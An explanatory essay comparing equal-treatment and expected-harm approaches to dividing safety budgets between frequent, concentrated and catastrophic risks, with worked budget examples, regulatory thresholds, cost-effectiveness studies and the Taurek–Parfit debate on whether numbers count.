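# Equal treatment and expected harm in dividing safety effort between rare and frequent harms

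## What is the choice between equal treatment and expected harm?

Governments, hospitals, regulators and firms have limited money for preventing harm, and they must decide how to divide it between frequent and rare failures. One common method is to estimate how much harm each danger will cause on average and to spend where a given sum prevents the most. Critics argue that everyone has an equal claim to protection, and that it is unfair to protect some people less because few others share their danger. The two approaches often lead to the same decision. They differ most clearly when protecting a small group costs a great deal per person. It is harder to say whether they also differ over disasters that would be enormous but will probably never happen, partly because people use the word "rare" both for these disasters and for dangers that affect few people.

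### A running example

Suppose an authority must protect 10 million people from three dangers. The frequent danger, F, consists of 100 separate fatal failures a year, each killing one person. The second, S, threatens 1,000 people whom the authority can identify, and kills ten of them each year. The third, C, is a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 100,000 people. F and C each threaten all 10 million people equally.

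| | F | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly risk of death for each person at risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

S and C both have ten expected deaths a year, but the authority would experience them very differently. S kills about ten people every year. C has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in fifty years, so an official could work on preventing it for a whole career and never learn whether the work made any difference.

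### What "rare" can mean

A harm may be rare because few people face it, as with S or a rare disease. The harm is not improbable for those people. Each person exposed to S faces a thousand times the risk that F poses to anyone.

C is rare because it will probably not happen, but it would harm a great many people if it did. The philosopher Stefánsson illustrates this kind of risk in *Catastrophic Risk* by comparing a one in a million chance of a million deaths with one certain death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

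Some harms have a low rate per use but a high total. The deaths in F might come from a device that people use 100 million times a year and that fails fatally once in a million uses. Its maker can truthfully call the failure rare, but the authority still counts 100 deaths a year. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 framework document of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a real example. In the second half of the 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from the use of gas, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, averaged 1 in 1,510,000 across everyone in Great Britain. In a population of roughly 57 million, that is nearly 40 deaths a year. HSE accepts that when very many people run a risk, a regulator may have to act on it even if it is low for each of them.

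People who argue from equal treatment usually have small groups in mind. Their standard example is a patient with a disease so rare that the drug for it costs more than a public insurer normally pays. People who argue from expected harm more often cite improbable disasters, because multiplying the probability by the size of the loss keeps a 1 in 10,000 chance from being ignored. Engineers and regulators deal daily with a third kind of rarity, low rates of harm per use. An argument about one kind of rarity may fail for another. For example, the complaint that an authority protects people less because few others share their danger applies to S but not to C, where everybody shares the danger.

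### Expected harm, cost-effectiveness and the QALY

To find the expected harm of a danger, one multiplies the probability of each possible harmful event by the size of the harm it would do, and adds up the products:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is the probability of an event and h the harm if it happens. C has only one event, so its expected harm is 1/10,000 × 100,000, or ten deaths a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts commonly measure severity by the number of people killed, so the product is a statistically expected number of deaths. Many analysts call this product "risk", a usage that entered the field with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. "Risk" can also mean the probability alone of a bad event, so "expected harm" is the clearer term.

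The authority can get the figure for F and S from its own records. It has no record for C, so the example assumes that the probability is known. This assumption is sometimes realistic. Stefánsson notes that scientists can calculate the probability of an asteroid collision with good confidence. For other catastrophes, people can say only that one outcome is more likely than another, or that the disaster is possible.

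Expected harm measures how large a danger is, but not how much of it money can prevent. The authority also needs to know cost-effectiveness, which is the harm averted, or the health gained, per unit of money or effort. If £5 million would prevent either five deaths from F or one death from S, spending on F is five times as cost-effective, even if S is the larger danger. The opportunity cost of spending the money on S is the five deaths that spending it on F would have prevented.

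Deaths are a crude unit for a health service, which must compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that make it more bearable. The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, allows that comparison. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, equates one QALY with a year of life in perfect health. Ten further years at 70 per cent of full health would count as seven QALYs. According to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, NICE has made over 1,500 recommendations since March 2000, based on both whether a treatment works and whether it is good value. A drug for a small group can be clearly effective and still be poor value. Dangers that are equal when measured in deaths can also differ when measured in another unit. If S killed mostly infants and C killed people of all ages, ten deaths from S would mean more lost years of life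 than ten from C.

### Formal and substantive equality

Formal equality is the principle that like cases should be treated alike. It goes back to Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) describes it as generally accepted. But the principle rules out nothing until someone says which similarities and differences matter. A woman in the S group may say that her case is like that of a person at risk from F, because both could die. An official may answer that her case is different, because protecting her costs five times as much. Both accept formal equality, but they disagree about whether cost, or the group size that explains it, is a relevant difference.

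The most widely held modern version of substantive equality says that all persons have equal worth and deserve equal concern and respect, which does not always mean identical treatment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals from giving them equal treatment. A town that warns hearing residents with sirens and deaf residents with flashing lights treats the two groups differently in order to treat them as equals.

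The same ambiguity arises in dividing a budget. Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, in which each gets the same amount, from proportional equality, in which amounts are proportional to some relevant quality. Numerically equal shares would give F, S and C a third of the money each. Shares proportional to expected deaths would give F five sixths and the other two a twelfth each. Shares proportional to the risk that each danger poses to an individual would give S over 99 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists efficiency among the usually accepted grounds for unequal shares, so a commitment to equality does not by itself rule out considering cost-effectiveness.

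### Five readings of "equal treatment"

Requiring the authority to treat people equally could mean at least five things in practice. Suppose first that it has enough money to remove any one of the three dangers for a year.

It could give each person equal weight, so that a death counts the same whoever dies and whatever the cause. The money then goes to F, where it prevents 100 deaths, far more than in S or C, which tie. This is expected-harm reasoning with lives as the unit. Anyone who thinks the people in S deserve more needs another idea of equality.

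Prices usually differ, though, and an authority may prefer to treat people equally by paying up to the same limit for each death averted. It sets a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally pay per unit of benefit, and funds every safeguard that costs less, however many people the danger kills. With a limit of £2 million, the authority would fund protection against F at £1 million per death averted and against C at £1.5 million. It would refuse to fund protection against S at £5 million, a plausible price when the whole cost of developing a safeguard falls on 1,000 people. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing a fatality, partly for consistency. According to the guidance, this change is likely to increase safety work in some areas and curb it where the benefits do not justify the costs.

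Someone in the S group will object that a uniform price per death averted does not protect everyone equally. If everyone at risk from F can get an effective safeguard and nobody in S can, equal access to protection requires spending on S first, even at £5 million per death averted. Equal access has little bearing on C, because everyone is equally unprotected from it unless some districts have shelters and others have none.

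The authority could also draw lots. If each danger had one chance in three, a person who would otherwise die from S would have the same chance of rescue as a person who would otherwise die from F. But in two draws out of three, the authority would give up the chance to save 100 people. Weighting the lottery by expected deaths would make this less likely, since F would have ten chances in twelve and S and C would have one each.

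People with an equal chance of rescue can still have unequal chances of harm. Stefánsson describes a choice in which either Ann dies for certain, or Ann and Bob each run an independent 50 per cent risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but only the second option gives Ann and Bob equal chances. Philosophers call this equality ex ante, because it concerns people's prospects before the outcome is known, whereas equality ex post concerns the outcome itself. By the ex ante standard, S is the most troubling of the three dangers, because it exposes 1,000 people to a high risk that no one else faces.

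Regulators can deal with concentrated risk more bluntly by setting the same ceiling for every individual. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion. Everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice becomes a maximum permitted risk. For members of the public, HSE suggests a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk of death, and it treats a risk of 1 in a million or less as broadly acceptable. S exceeds the limit a hundredfold, so the authority would have to reduce it almost regardless of cost. F falls between the two figures, where the decision depends largely on costs and benefits. C only just reaches 1 in a million and would hardly call for action.

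That verdict on C depends on where the deaths would occur. If C threatened to kill all 100,000 people in a single city, each inhabitant would face a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, but the expected number of deaths would be the same. HSE offers its figures as guidelines and has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. In a note updated in June 2025, HSE said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

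None of the five readings by itself puts C ahead of S. The authority would put C ahead only if it found that protection against C was cheaper, or held that 100,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over time.

### Where the dispute developed

The argument from formal equality was developed in most detail in debates about rare diseases. A drug costs roughly as much to develop for a few hundred patients as for a million, so the price per patient is high, and ethicists disagree about whether a public health service should therefore pay more per QALY. The ethics of rescue considers a starker case, in which a rescuer can reach either one stranded person or five others, but not both. Philosophers dispute whether the rescuer should save the larger group or give each of the six an equal chance of being saved. Safety regulators faced the problem in practice at nuclear power stations,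 at chemical plants and on the railways. HSE contrasts the equity-based criterion with a utility-based one, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, and reports objections to relying on either alone. A fixed limit can lead to disproportionately expensive precautions, while weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on the risk that one person may have to bear.

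## How does expected-harm reasoning divide a safety budget?

An official who wants to reduce expected harm can rank the dangers by size and deal with the largest first, which puts F, with 100 expected deaths a year, well ahead of S and C, with ten each. Or she can spend the budget a little at a time, putting each further sum where it prevents the most deaths. Economists call this second method spending at the margin, and it is the one that minimises the remaining harm. The next million dollars may prevent very little harm even against a large danger, because authorities tend to take the cheap and effective precautions first.

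### Where the next million does most

Give the authority $10 million a year, and suppose that all three dangers respond to money in the same way. Spending x million dollars on a danger leaves

expected deaths remaining = H × e^(−0.5x)

where H is the number of expected deaths with no spending and e is about 2.718. Each million then removes about 39 per cent of whatever harm is left. The first million spent on F prevents 39 deaths, the second 24, the third 14, the fourth 9, the fifth 5 and the sixth only 3. The first million spent on S or C prevents almost 4. So once F has had $5 million, the official can save more people by turning to S and C. If she goes on choosing the best use for each million, she ends with six for F and two each for S and C.

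If the last dollar spent on F prevents more harm than the last dollar spent on S, the official can prevent more harm in total by moving a dollar from S to F. The same reasoning applies to any pair of dangers. At the best division, therefore, the last dollar spent on each funded danger prevents the same amount of harm, and a danger gets no money only if even its first dollar would prevent less than that.

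Under the formula, a small further sum reduces harm at a rate of 0.5 × H × e^(−0.5x) deaths per million dollars, which is half of the harm remaining. The three rates are equal when the three remaining harms are equal. Call that common level R. Each danger needs 2 ln(H/R) million dollars to reach it, and the three sums must use up the budget:

2 ln(100/R) + 2 ln(10/R) + 2 ln(10/R) = 10

R comes to about 4.07 expected deaths for each danger, or 12.2 in all. Other ways of dividing the same money leave more.

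| Division of $10 million | F | S | C | Expected deaths left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Everything to the largest danger | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20.7 |
| In proportion to expected deaths | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 14.7 |
| Each dollar where it averts most | 6.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 12.2 |

S and C together account for a sixth of the expected deaths, yet they receive more than a third of the money. Expected-harm reasoning funds these rare harms because spending on F has diminishing returns. But the first $4.6 million all goes to F, because more than ten expected deaths from F remain until that much is spent. An authority with $4 million following the same rule would spend nothing on S and C.

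The remedy for C may also work less well than the others. The next table changes only the 0.5 in the formula for C.

| Strength of the remedy for C | F | S | C | Expected deaths left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the others (0.125) | 7.30 | 2.70 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Half (0.25) | 6.65 | 2.04 | 1.31 | 14.4 |
| The same (0.5) | 6.40 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 12.2 |
| Double (1.0) | 6.49 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 9.8 |

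At a quarter of the strength, C gets nothing, although its expected harm is as large as that of S. Its first dollars would avert 1.25 deaths per million dollars, while the last dollars spent on F and S still avert 1.3. At double the strength, C gets slightly less than before because less money is needed. A danger's share of the budget is therefore a poor measure of how seriously an authority takes it. The same arithmetic can work against S if a safeguard has a fixed cost that only 1,000 people share.

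### How a threshold follows from the budget

In the original division, the last dollars avert about two deaths per million dollars, or one death for every $490,000. With a fixed budget, that price becomes the authority's cost-effectiveness threshold, because paying more per death averted for a new safeguard would mean giving up cheaper protection elsewhere. *Health Economic Assessment*, a review of the criteria for funding medicines, reports that in 1973 Weinstein and Zeckhauser proposed a way to find such a threshold. A payer lists medicines from the lowest to the highest cost per unit of health and funds them in order until the money is gone. The threshold is the cost per unit of health of the last medicine funded.

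Culyer (2015), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds in health care*, pictures treatments as books on a shelf, arranged from tallest to shortest. A book's height is the health the treatment yields per dollar, and its thickness is the treatment's total cost. To get the most health from its budget, a health service takes books from the tall end until the money runs out. Many effective treatments lie beyond that point, so proof that a treatment works is not enough to get it funded.

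A larger budget also covers less cost-effective options, so it raises the threshold, which is the highest price the service will pay for a given benefit. If the authority in the example had $20 million, its threshold would rise from $490,000 to $2.6 million per death averted, and with $5 million it would fall to about $210,000. Culyer concludes that nobody can set a threshold independently of the budget. The World Health Organization's guidance, as he describes it, counted a treatment in Tanzania as relatively cost-effective if it cost less than about $7,300 per year of healthy life gained. The estimate available at the time for a plausible threshold was $45 to $912. A country that used $7,300 as its threshold would soon exhaust its funds and leave much better treatments unfunded.

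Real health services did not choose their treatments in perfect order. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care...*, therefore define the threshold as the additional cost that makes the system forgo one QALY elsewhere. Culyer notes that in a service that still funds some poor treatments, a new treatment may displace little health, so the right threshold is higher than it would be in a perfectly ordered service.

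### Putting a price on expected deaths

Cost-benefit analysis can also be used to set the size of the budget, because it puts a price on each expected death averted, called the value of a statistical life. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) defines this as the change in wealth that would compensate a person for a small change in the risk of dying, divided by the change in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that value for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

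At this price, the yearly deaths from F count as a loss of $1.42 billion and those from S and C as a loss of $142 million each, so S and C count equally. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) relates a sharper case from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, so removing any one of them has the same value in a plain cost-benefit analysis.

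The price also shows how tight the authority's budget is. If it funded every precaution that cost less than $14.2 million per death averted, it would spend about $30 million and reduce expected deaths to less than half a death a year. With $10 million, it has to refuse many precautions that are worth more than they cost. A threshold based on the budget equals a value based on what people would pay for safety only if the budget is just large enough to fund every precaution worth its cost.

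### The moral case for the rule

Dividing money at the margin is also a form of equal treatment, since each expected death counts once. If the authority splits its budget equally between F, S and C, about ten more deaths can be expected each year than under the best division. Equal shares would save about two more people from S and two more from C, but about 15 more would die from F. Nobody could name those 15 in advance, but that doesn't weaken their claim to protection. Culyer makes the point bluntly in a heading, "Choosing badly kills". Charlton (2022), in *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis*, also makes it about health care, arguing that pursuing efficiency means recognising the moral claims of those who would suffer if the resources went elsewhere as well as the claims of those who would benefit from a new treatment.

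Another argument for minimizing expected deaths is based on self-interest. A resident who did not know whether she belonged to the S group, and who thought herself equally likely to be any of the 10 million, would want the division with the fewest expected deaths because it would give her the best chance of surviving the year. However, people in the S group usually know that they belong to it.

Whether agencies count every death equally depends on the value they assign to a life. In theory, the value of a statistical life rises with a person's wealth, because richer people will pay more for safety. Adler and colleagues report that agencies almost always disregard such differences and use a single value. Officials rejected a higher value for airline passengers, even though the passengers would have both paid for the regulation and benefited from it. A lower value for older people in air-pollution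 rules drew criticism. In 2024, guidance from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued a child's life at twice an adult's. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages.

### What other ways of choosing have cost

Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 life-saving programmes and found large differences in what agencies paid to save a life. The best-known comparison, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million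 for the control of toxic substances. These prices are now about three decades old, so they are useful as history but not as a guide to current costs.

In a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American policy institute, Tengs compared several ways of choosing which measures to fund. She used ten measures and a budget of about $210 million. By her estimate, the country spent roughly that much on the ten measures and saved 7,645 life-years annually.

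| Which measures to fund first | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| Those affecting the most people | 8,999 |
| Those saving the most life-years in total | 8,357 |
| Those with the lowest total cost | 8,367 |
| Those with the lowest cost per life-year | 9,325 |

Choosing by cost-effectiveness saved the most life-years, as it must when a payer can fund measures in part. It saved only about 3.5 per cent more than choosing by the number of people affected, though ten measures are too few to show how large the gap would be in general. Tengs also gives an example in which the cost-effective choice favours a small group. Banning asbestos in brake blocks would protect a limited number of exposed workers at about $29,000 per life-year. Seat belts on school buses would protect millions of children but cost $2.8 million per life-year, because fatal bus accidents are so rare.

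Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated that a larger set of 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years. They estimated that spending the same money differently could have saved about twice as many life-years, and they put the loss at 60,200 lives a year. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling examined this estimate in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the set, yet Tengs had said that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures. Heinzerling inferred that the study reallocated money from at least 59 measures on which nobody was required to spend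 it. Tengs replied that experts she had consulted said some of these measures might be partly in use without a rule. Heinzerling thought firms were unlikely to adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

She also found that some measures were entered more than once, sometimes with very different cost estimates. One estimate for controlling arsenic at glass plants was $2.3 million per life-year and another was $51 million. The study left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which are among the main reasons for controlling toxic substances. It also discounted future life-years at 5 per cent a year, so the last year of a life extended by 42 years counted as about an eighth of a year. Cancer tends to develop late in life and long after exposure, so this method makes measures against it look like especially poor value.

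Her criticism badly weakens the figure of 60,200 lives and the verdict on toxic substances, but it does less to weaken the general finding that similar sums buy very unequal amounts of safety. Within medicine alone, the 1997 report puts sickle cell screening for newborns at $236 per life-year and heart transplants at $158,000, and disputes about unimplemented regulations do not affect that gap. But if two analysts' estimates for one measure can differ more than twentyfold, some of the spread across the 587 measures must reflect disagreement between analysts rather than real differences in value.

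Large gaps are still easy to find. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that it costs about $7,000 to avert the death of a young child by distributing malaria nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. The US Department of Transportation's value for a statistical life is about 2,000 times as high. A national transport department has no mandate to buy malaria nets, so the comparison doesn't show that it wastes money, but a donor who is free to choose between causes faces a gap of about this size.

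### Guesses, indivisible projects and concentrated risk

The marginal rule requires a probability for each danger, and for C the authority has only an estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the best division gives C $4.9 million and leaves S with less than $300,000. If it is 1 in 100,000, C should get nothing. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened, and here that error can make the difference between giving C half the budget and giving it none. Rheinberger and Treich report that the economist Martin Weitzman was even more sceptical. He argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess "fat-tailed" risks, in which the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow.

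One response to such uncertainty is to stop publishing the numbers. In January 2026 the EPA said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules, because doing so had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency will still quantify the reductions in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act directs it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised benefits. Still, an official who has a dollar figure for costs but none for benefits has to make the same choice with less information. A range of estimates would convey the uncertainty and still let the official compare benefits with costs.

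The rule also assumes that an authority can buy protection in small amounts, because the threshold is reliable only for changes that are small relative to the budget. Suppose that the only defence against C is a single $6 million project that removes 95 per cent of the danger, at about $630,000 per expected death averted. If the authority is spending its whole budget on F and S, the last death averted there costs about $770,000, so the project appears to pass the threshold. But funding it would raise total expected deaths from 15 to 24, because the $6 million withdrawn from F and S would include money that averts far more deaths per dollar than the last dollar spent there.

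Health services met this problem with sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C that many of them judged cost-effective but hesitated to buy for everyone who needed it. In 2016 NICE proposed a way to delay treatments that would cost the health service more than £20 million a year. Critics called such policies "numerical discrimination", this time against people whose disease is common. Charlton agrees that they can be unfair. She compares one drug that would cost $100 million a year with four equally cost-effective drugs for less common diseases that would together cost the same. Adopting the four would displace as much other care as adopting the one, so a payer that approves each of the four but refuses the one disadvantages the larger group of patients without improving health overall.

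Even with better data and smaller projects, the marginal rule would still take no account of who bears the risk. The best division leaves about four expected deaths from each danger. That is a yearly risk of about 1 in 2.5 million for someone exposed to F, but about 1 in 250 for someone in the S group, which is some forty times the limit that HSE suggests for members of the public. Bringing the S group's risk down to that limit would take $9.2 million of the $10 million and leave about 77 expected deaths from all three dangers, instead of 12.

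Adler and colleagues show that this indifference comes from how analysts add up the benefits. People at high risk will usually pay more for a given reduction in risk, so a cost-benefit analysis that used each person's own value would favour S. Agencies remove that effect when they apply a single value to everyone. Another approach, ex ante prioritarianism, gives extra weight to improving the prospects of those whose expected well-being is lowest. An authority that adopted it would spend more on S than the marginal rule allows and would have to accept more deaths in total.

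## Is the number of people affected a moral reason?

An official who refuses to protect the S group may explain that the danger affects few people. She could mean that each person in the group has a weaker claim because few others share it, that there are fewer claims to add together, or that each person costs more to protect.

If people have equal worth, a person's claim is no weaker because fewer people share her risk. A woman in the S group who dies loses as much as someone who dies from F, and she would lose just as much if a million others faced the same risk. If her claim grew stronger each time someone joined the group, its strength would depend on something that has nothing to do with her. Cost per person matters for a separate reason, which is the opportunity cost to other people. The debate about rare diseases centres on that opportunity cost.

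The idea that there are fewer claims to add together is harder to judge. To hold cost equal, suppose that the same sum would prevent either all 100 deaths from F or all ten from S, but not both. An official who adds up deaths would prevent the deaths from F. Some philosophers deny that she has any duty to do so merely because F would kill more people.

### Taurek's coin toss

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines someone who has a small supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin if he had no special concern for any of them, because a toss gives all six an even chance, which seems to him the best way to show equal concern.

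Taurek's central argument is that nobody bears the combined loss of five deaths. If the five die, each of them loses his own life, which is what David would lose. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Taurek thinks a rescuer should compare David's loss with that of each other person, one at a time, and in every comparison the losses are equal. He would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth more to him, but he wants to rescue people because of what their lives mean to them.

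Taurek also denies that five deaths are simply a worse outcome than one. He calls an outcome worse only for particular people, so for him the five deaths are worse for the five, and David's death is worse for David.

Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the others. From this he infers that another owner who knew and liked David could give it to him. A real duty to save the five, such as a contract to supply them, would hold even if the owner preferred someone else. So Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have a special obligation of this kind.

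Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek says only that he would toss a coin, though many readers have taken him to require it. On Muñoz's reading, a rescuer may save either group or toss a coin, but she may not stand by when she could easily help, or leave out a member of her chosen group when including that person requires no sacrifice. An authority that chose F would still have to prevent as many of the 100 deaths as it could afford to.

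### Parfit's replies

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David may keep the drug because he would otherwise lose his own life. Philosophers call this permission agent-relative because it belongs to the person who would bear the loss, so a rescuer who stands to lose nothing does not have it. Parfit illustrates this with a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Many people think the second stranger may save his own arm, but that a bystander who can save either without losing anything must save the life. Taurek accepts that the bystander may save the arm, which few others would. His argument from friendship has even less force for a public authority, which has no friends among the claimants and spends money that belongs to all of them.

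Parfit also defends the idea of a sum of suffering. A person can judge that fifty headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she never feels all fifty at once. If headaches at different times can add up to more suffering, he sees no reason why headaches in different people should not. This makes the sum intelligible, but it doesn't prove that the sum matters morally. The woman has to live through all fifty of her headaches, whereas nobody lives through all fifty when they are spread over fifty people. Parfit recognizes this difference and treats the moral version of Taurek's view separately. On that version, it is no worse for a million people to each suffer a harm than for one person to suffer the same harm. Parfit can think of nobody else who believes this except the writer C. S. Lewis.

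Parfit's last reply is about equality. Taurek had compared saving the larger group with giving priority to people of high intelligence or social standing. Parfit objects that this kind of priority gives some people extra weight, while a rescuer who saves the five gives all six the same weight. He writes: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that there is some reason to toss a coin, because David has done nothing to deserve his bad luck. But a coin toss can only move the bad luck to someone else, and Parfit thinks the lives of the five outweigh whatever the toss gains.

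### The balancing argument

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up people's losses, that equal consideration requires saving the larger group. An example with three people, Al, Bob and Cait, illustrates their argument.

1. A rescuer can save either Al or Bob. Their claims are equally strong, so they balance.
2. Cait then appears beside Bob, and the rescuer can save either Al alone or both Bob and Cait.
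3. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, she acts exactly as she would have acted without Cait there.
4. Cait's claim has then made no difference, although it is as strong as Al's.
5. To give Cait equal consideration, the rescuer must let her claim break the tie, and so must save Bob and Cait.

If we apply this reasoning to the authority's choice, ten of the deaths from F balance the ten from S. No deaths from S balance the other ninety from F, so the authority should prevent F.

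Otsuka (2004), in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, doubts that anyone can justify saving more people without combining their claims. He had already attacked this tie-breaking argument in a 2000 article. Scanlon's theory allows only objections that individuals can raise on their own behalf. Bob and Cait each have a claim equal to Al's. Cait's claim breaks the tie only if Bob's has already cancelled Al's, so the rescuer is weighing Bob and Cait together against Al. The argument therefore seems to depend on the kind of combining it was meant to avoid.

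Someone who agrees with Taurek can also reject the fourth step. If Cait were alone on her side, her claim would give her an even chance against Al, so it has weight. Otsuka argued in 2000, as quoted by Muñoz, that a follower of Taurek can give "equal and positive weight" to each life. On this view, Cait's claim still cannot add to Bob's. The balancing argument will persuade people who think each extra claim must be able to change the result, but Taurek denies something close to that.

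### Can equality settle the dispute?

Muñoz uses the theory of voting to argue that equal treatment alone cannot show that numbers count. A voting rule is anonymous if the result never depends on who holds which preference. Majority rule is anonymous because two voters can exchange preferences without changing the outcome. A unanimity rule is also anonymous, since every voter has the same veto. Muñoz likens the duty to save the larger group to majority rule and Taurek's view to unanimity, because for Taurek one person's claim is enough to prevent a duty to save the others. Both views treat people as equals, so Parfit needs a further premise to get from "each counts for one" to "more count for more".

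The balancing argument also assumes responsiveness, the requirement that one additional person be able to break a tie. Many fair voting rules lack this property. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, one voter switching sides may not change the result, even though all voters have equal power.

Another of Kamm's arguments compares outcomes. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Cait and worse for no one. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Al alone. Therefore saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al. This argument depends on the added premise that lives are fungible, so that Al's can replace Bob's in any comparison. A follower of Taurek can reply that the two lives are only on a par, meaning that neither is more valuable but each is valuable in its own way, and that two things on a par need not compare in the same way with a third.

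Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue instead from fair distribution. In their example, a commander can send armour either to an outpost with one soldier or to an outpost with five, and anyone without armour will die. If there were enough armour, all six should get it, so they think the commander should come as close to that as possible by equipping the five. This relies on the further premise that it is better to spread a good over as many people as possible. Ordinary measures of inequality don't all support that premise. The sum of the differences between each pair of soldiers is five whichever outpost gets the armour. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when a good is more concentrated, is 5/6 if one soldier has armour and 1/6 if five do.

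Muñoz is equally critical of Taurek's claim that counting numbers shows unequal concern, which he thinks Taurek merely asserts. He finds Taurek's conclusion extreme and almost incredible, but ends by conjecturing that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count. If he is right, neither the S group nor an official who prefers F can prove their case simply by appealing to equality.

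### What happens if nobody adds claims

A view can treat people as equals and still be inconsistent. Otsuka argues that a view is inconsistent if it refuses to add different people's claims together but still compares individuals and helps whoever would gain more. He imagines three pills and four people whose arms and legs are paralysed. One pill restores both arms to any one of the first three people, and extra pills have no further effect on them. The fourth person, whom Cohen calls Susan in *Don't Count on Taurek*, regains one limb for each pill she takes.

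| Pills for Susan | Result for the other three | Result for Susan |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three regain both arms | No change |
| One | Two regain both arms | One arm |
| Two | One regains both arms | Both arms |
| Three | No change | Both arms and one leg |

Giving Susan no pills is better than giving her one, since that pill would restore two limbs to someone else and only one to her. For the same reason, giving her one is better than giving her two, and two is better than three. But with all three pills she would regain three limbs, while nobody else could regain more than two. Someone who refuses to add the gains of the other three people must therefore prefer giving her all three to giving her none. These preferences are circular, so whatever the rescuer does, another option is better.

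Cohen reports Kirsten Meyer's reply that when people start equally badly off and each would gain a serious benefit, the one who would gain more does not have a stronger claim. On this view, the rescuer has no preference between the four options and should give everyone a chance. Cohen objects with a case in which two people are falling into separate volcanoes and one would suffer far more than the other. It seems clear that the rescuer should save the one who would suffer more, even though both face serious harm.

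Taurek could avoid the circle by refusing to say that the larger individual loss should come first. He comes close to this when he allows a bystander to save an arm rather than a life. Otsuka thinks this move makes his view even harder to believe.

Otsuka acknowledges that people who add claims in the ordinary way also face a problem. In another of his cases, 26 buttons each prevent an afternoon of pain. The first spares one person the most excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people as the one before it a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people the mildest pain. Most people would prefer each button to the one before it, yet they would also choose the first over the last. Otsuka suspects that this circle comes from our habit of neglecting very small differences. The pills case involves no such small steps, so he thinks those who refuse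 to add face the more serious problem.

### Lotteries weighted by numbers

A view between Taurek's and Parfit's is that numbers should affect people's chances of being saved without deciding who is saved. Cohen lists Kamm, Jens Timmermann and Martin Peterson among the philosophers who have explored or defended it. One way to apply it is to hold a lottery in which one name is drawn from everyone's, and that person is saved together with anyone who can be saved at the same time. David would have a one-in-six chance of being saved, and each of the five would have a five-in-six chance.

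If the authority used this method, F would have a ten in eleven chance of being chosen and S would have a one in eleven chance. On average, the method would prevent about 92 deaths a year, compared with 55 for a fair coin and 100 for always choosing F. A weighted lottery therefore prevents about eight fewer deaths a year than always choosing F, but it gives the people who would die from S a small chance of being saved instead of none.

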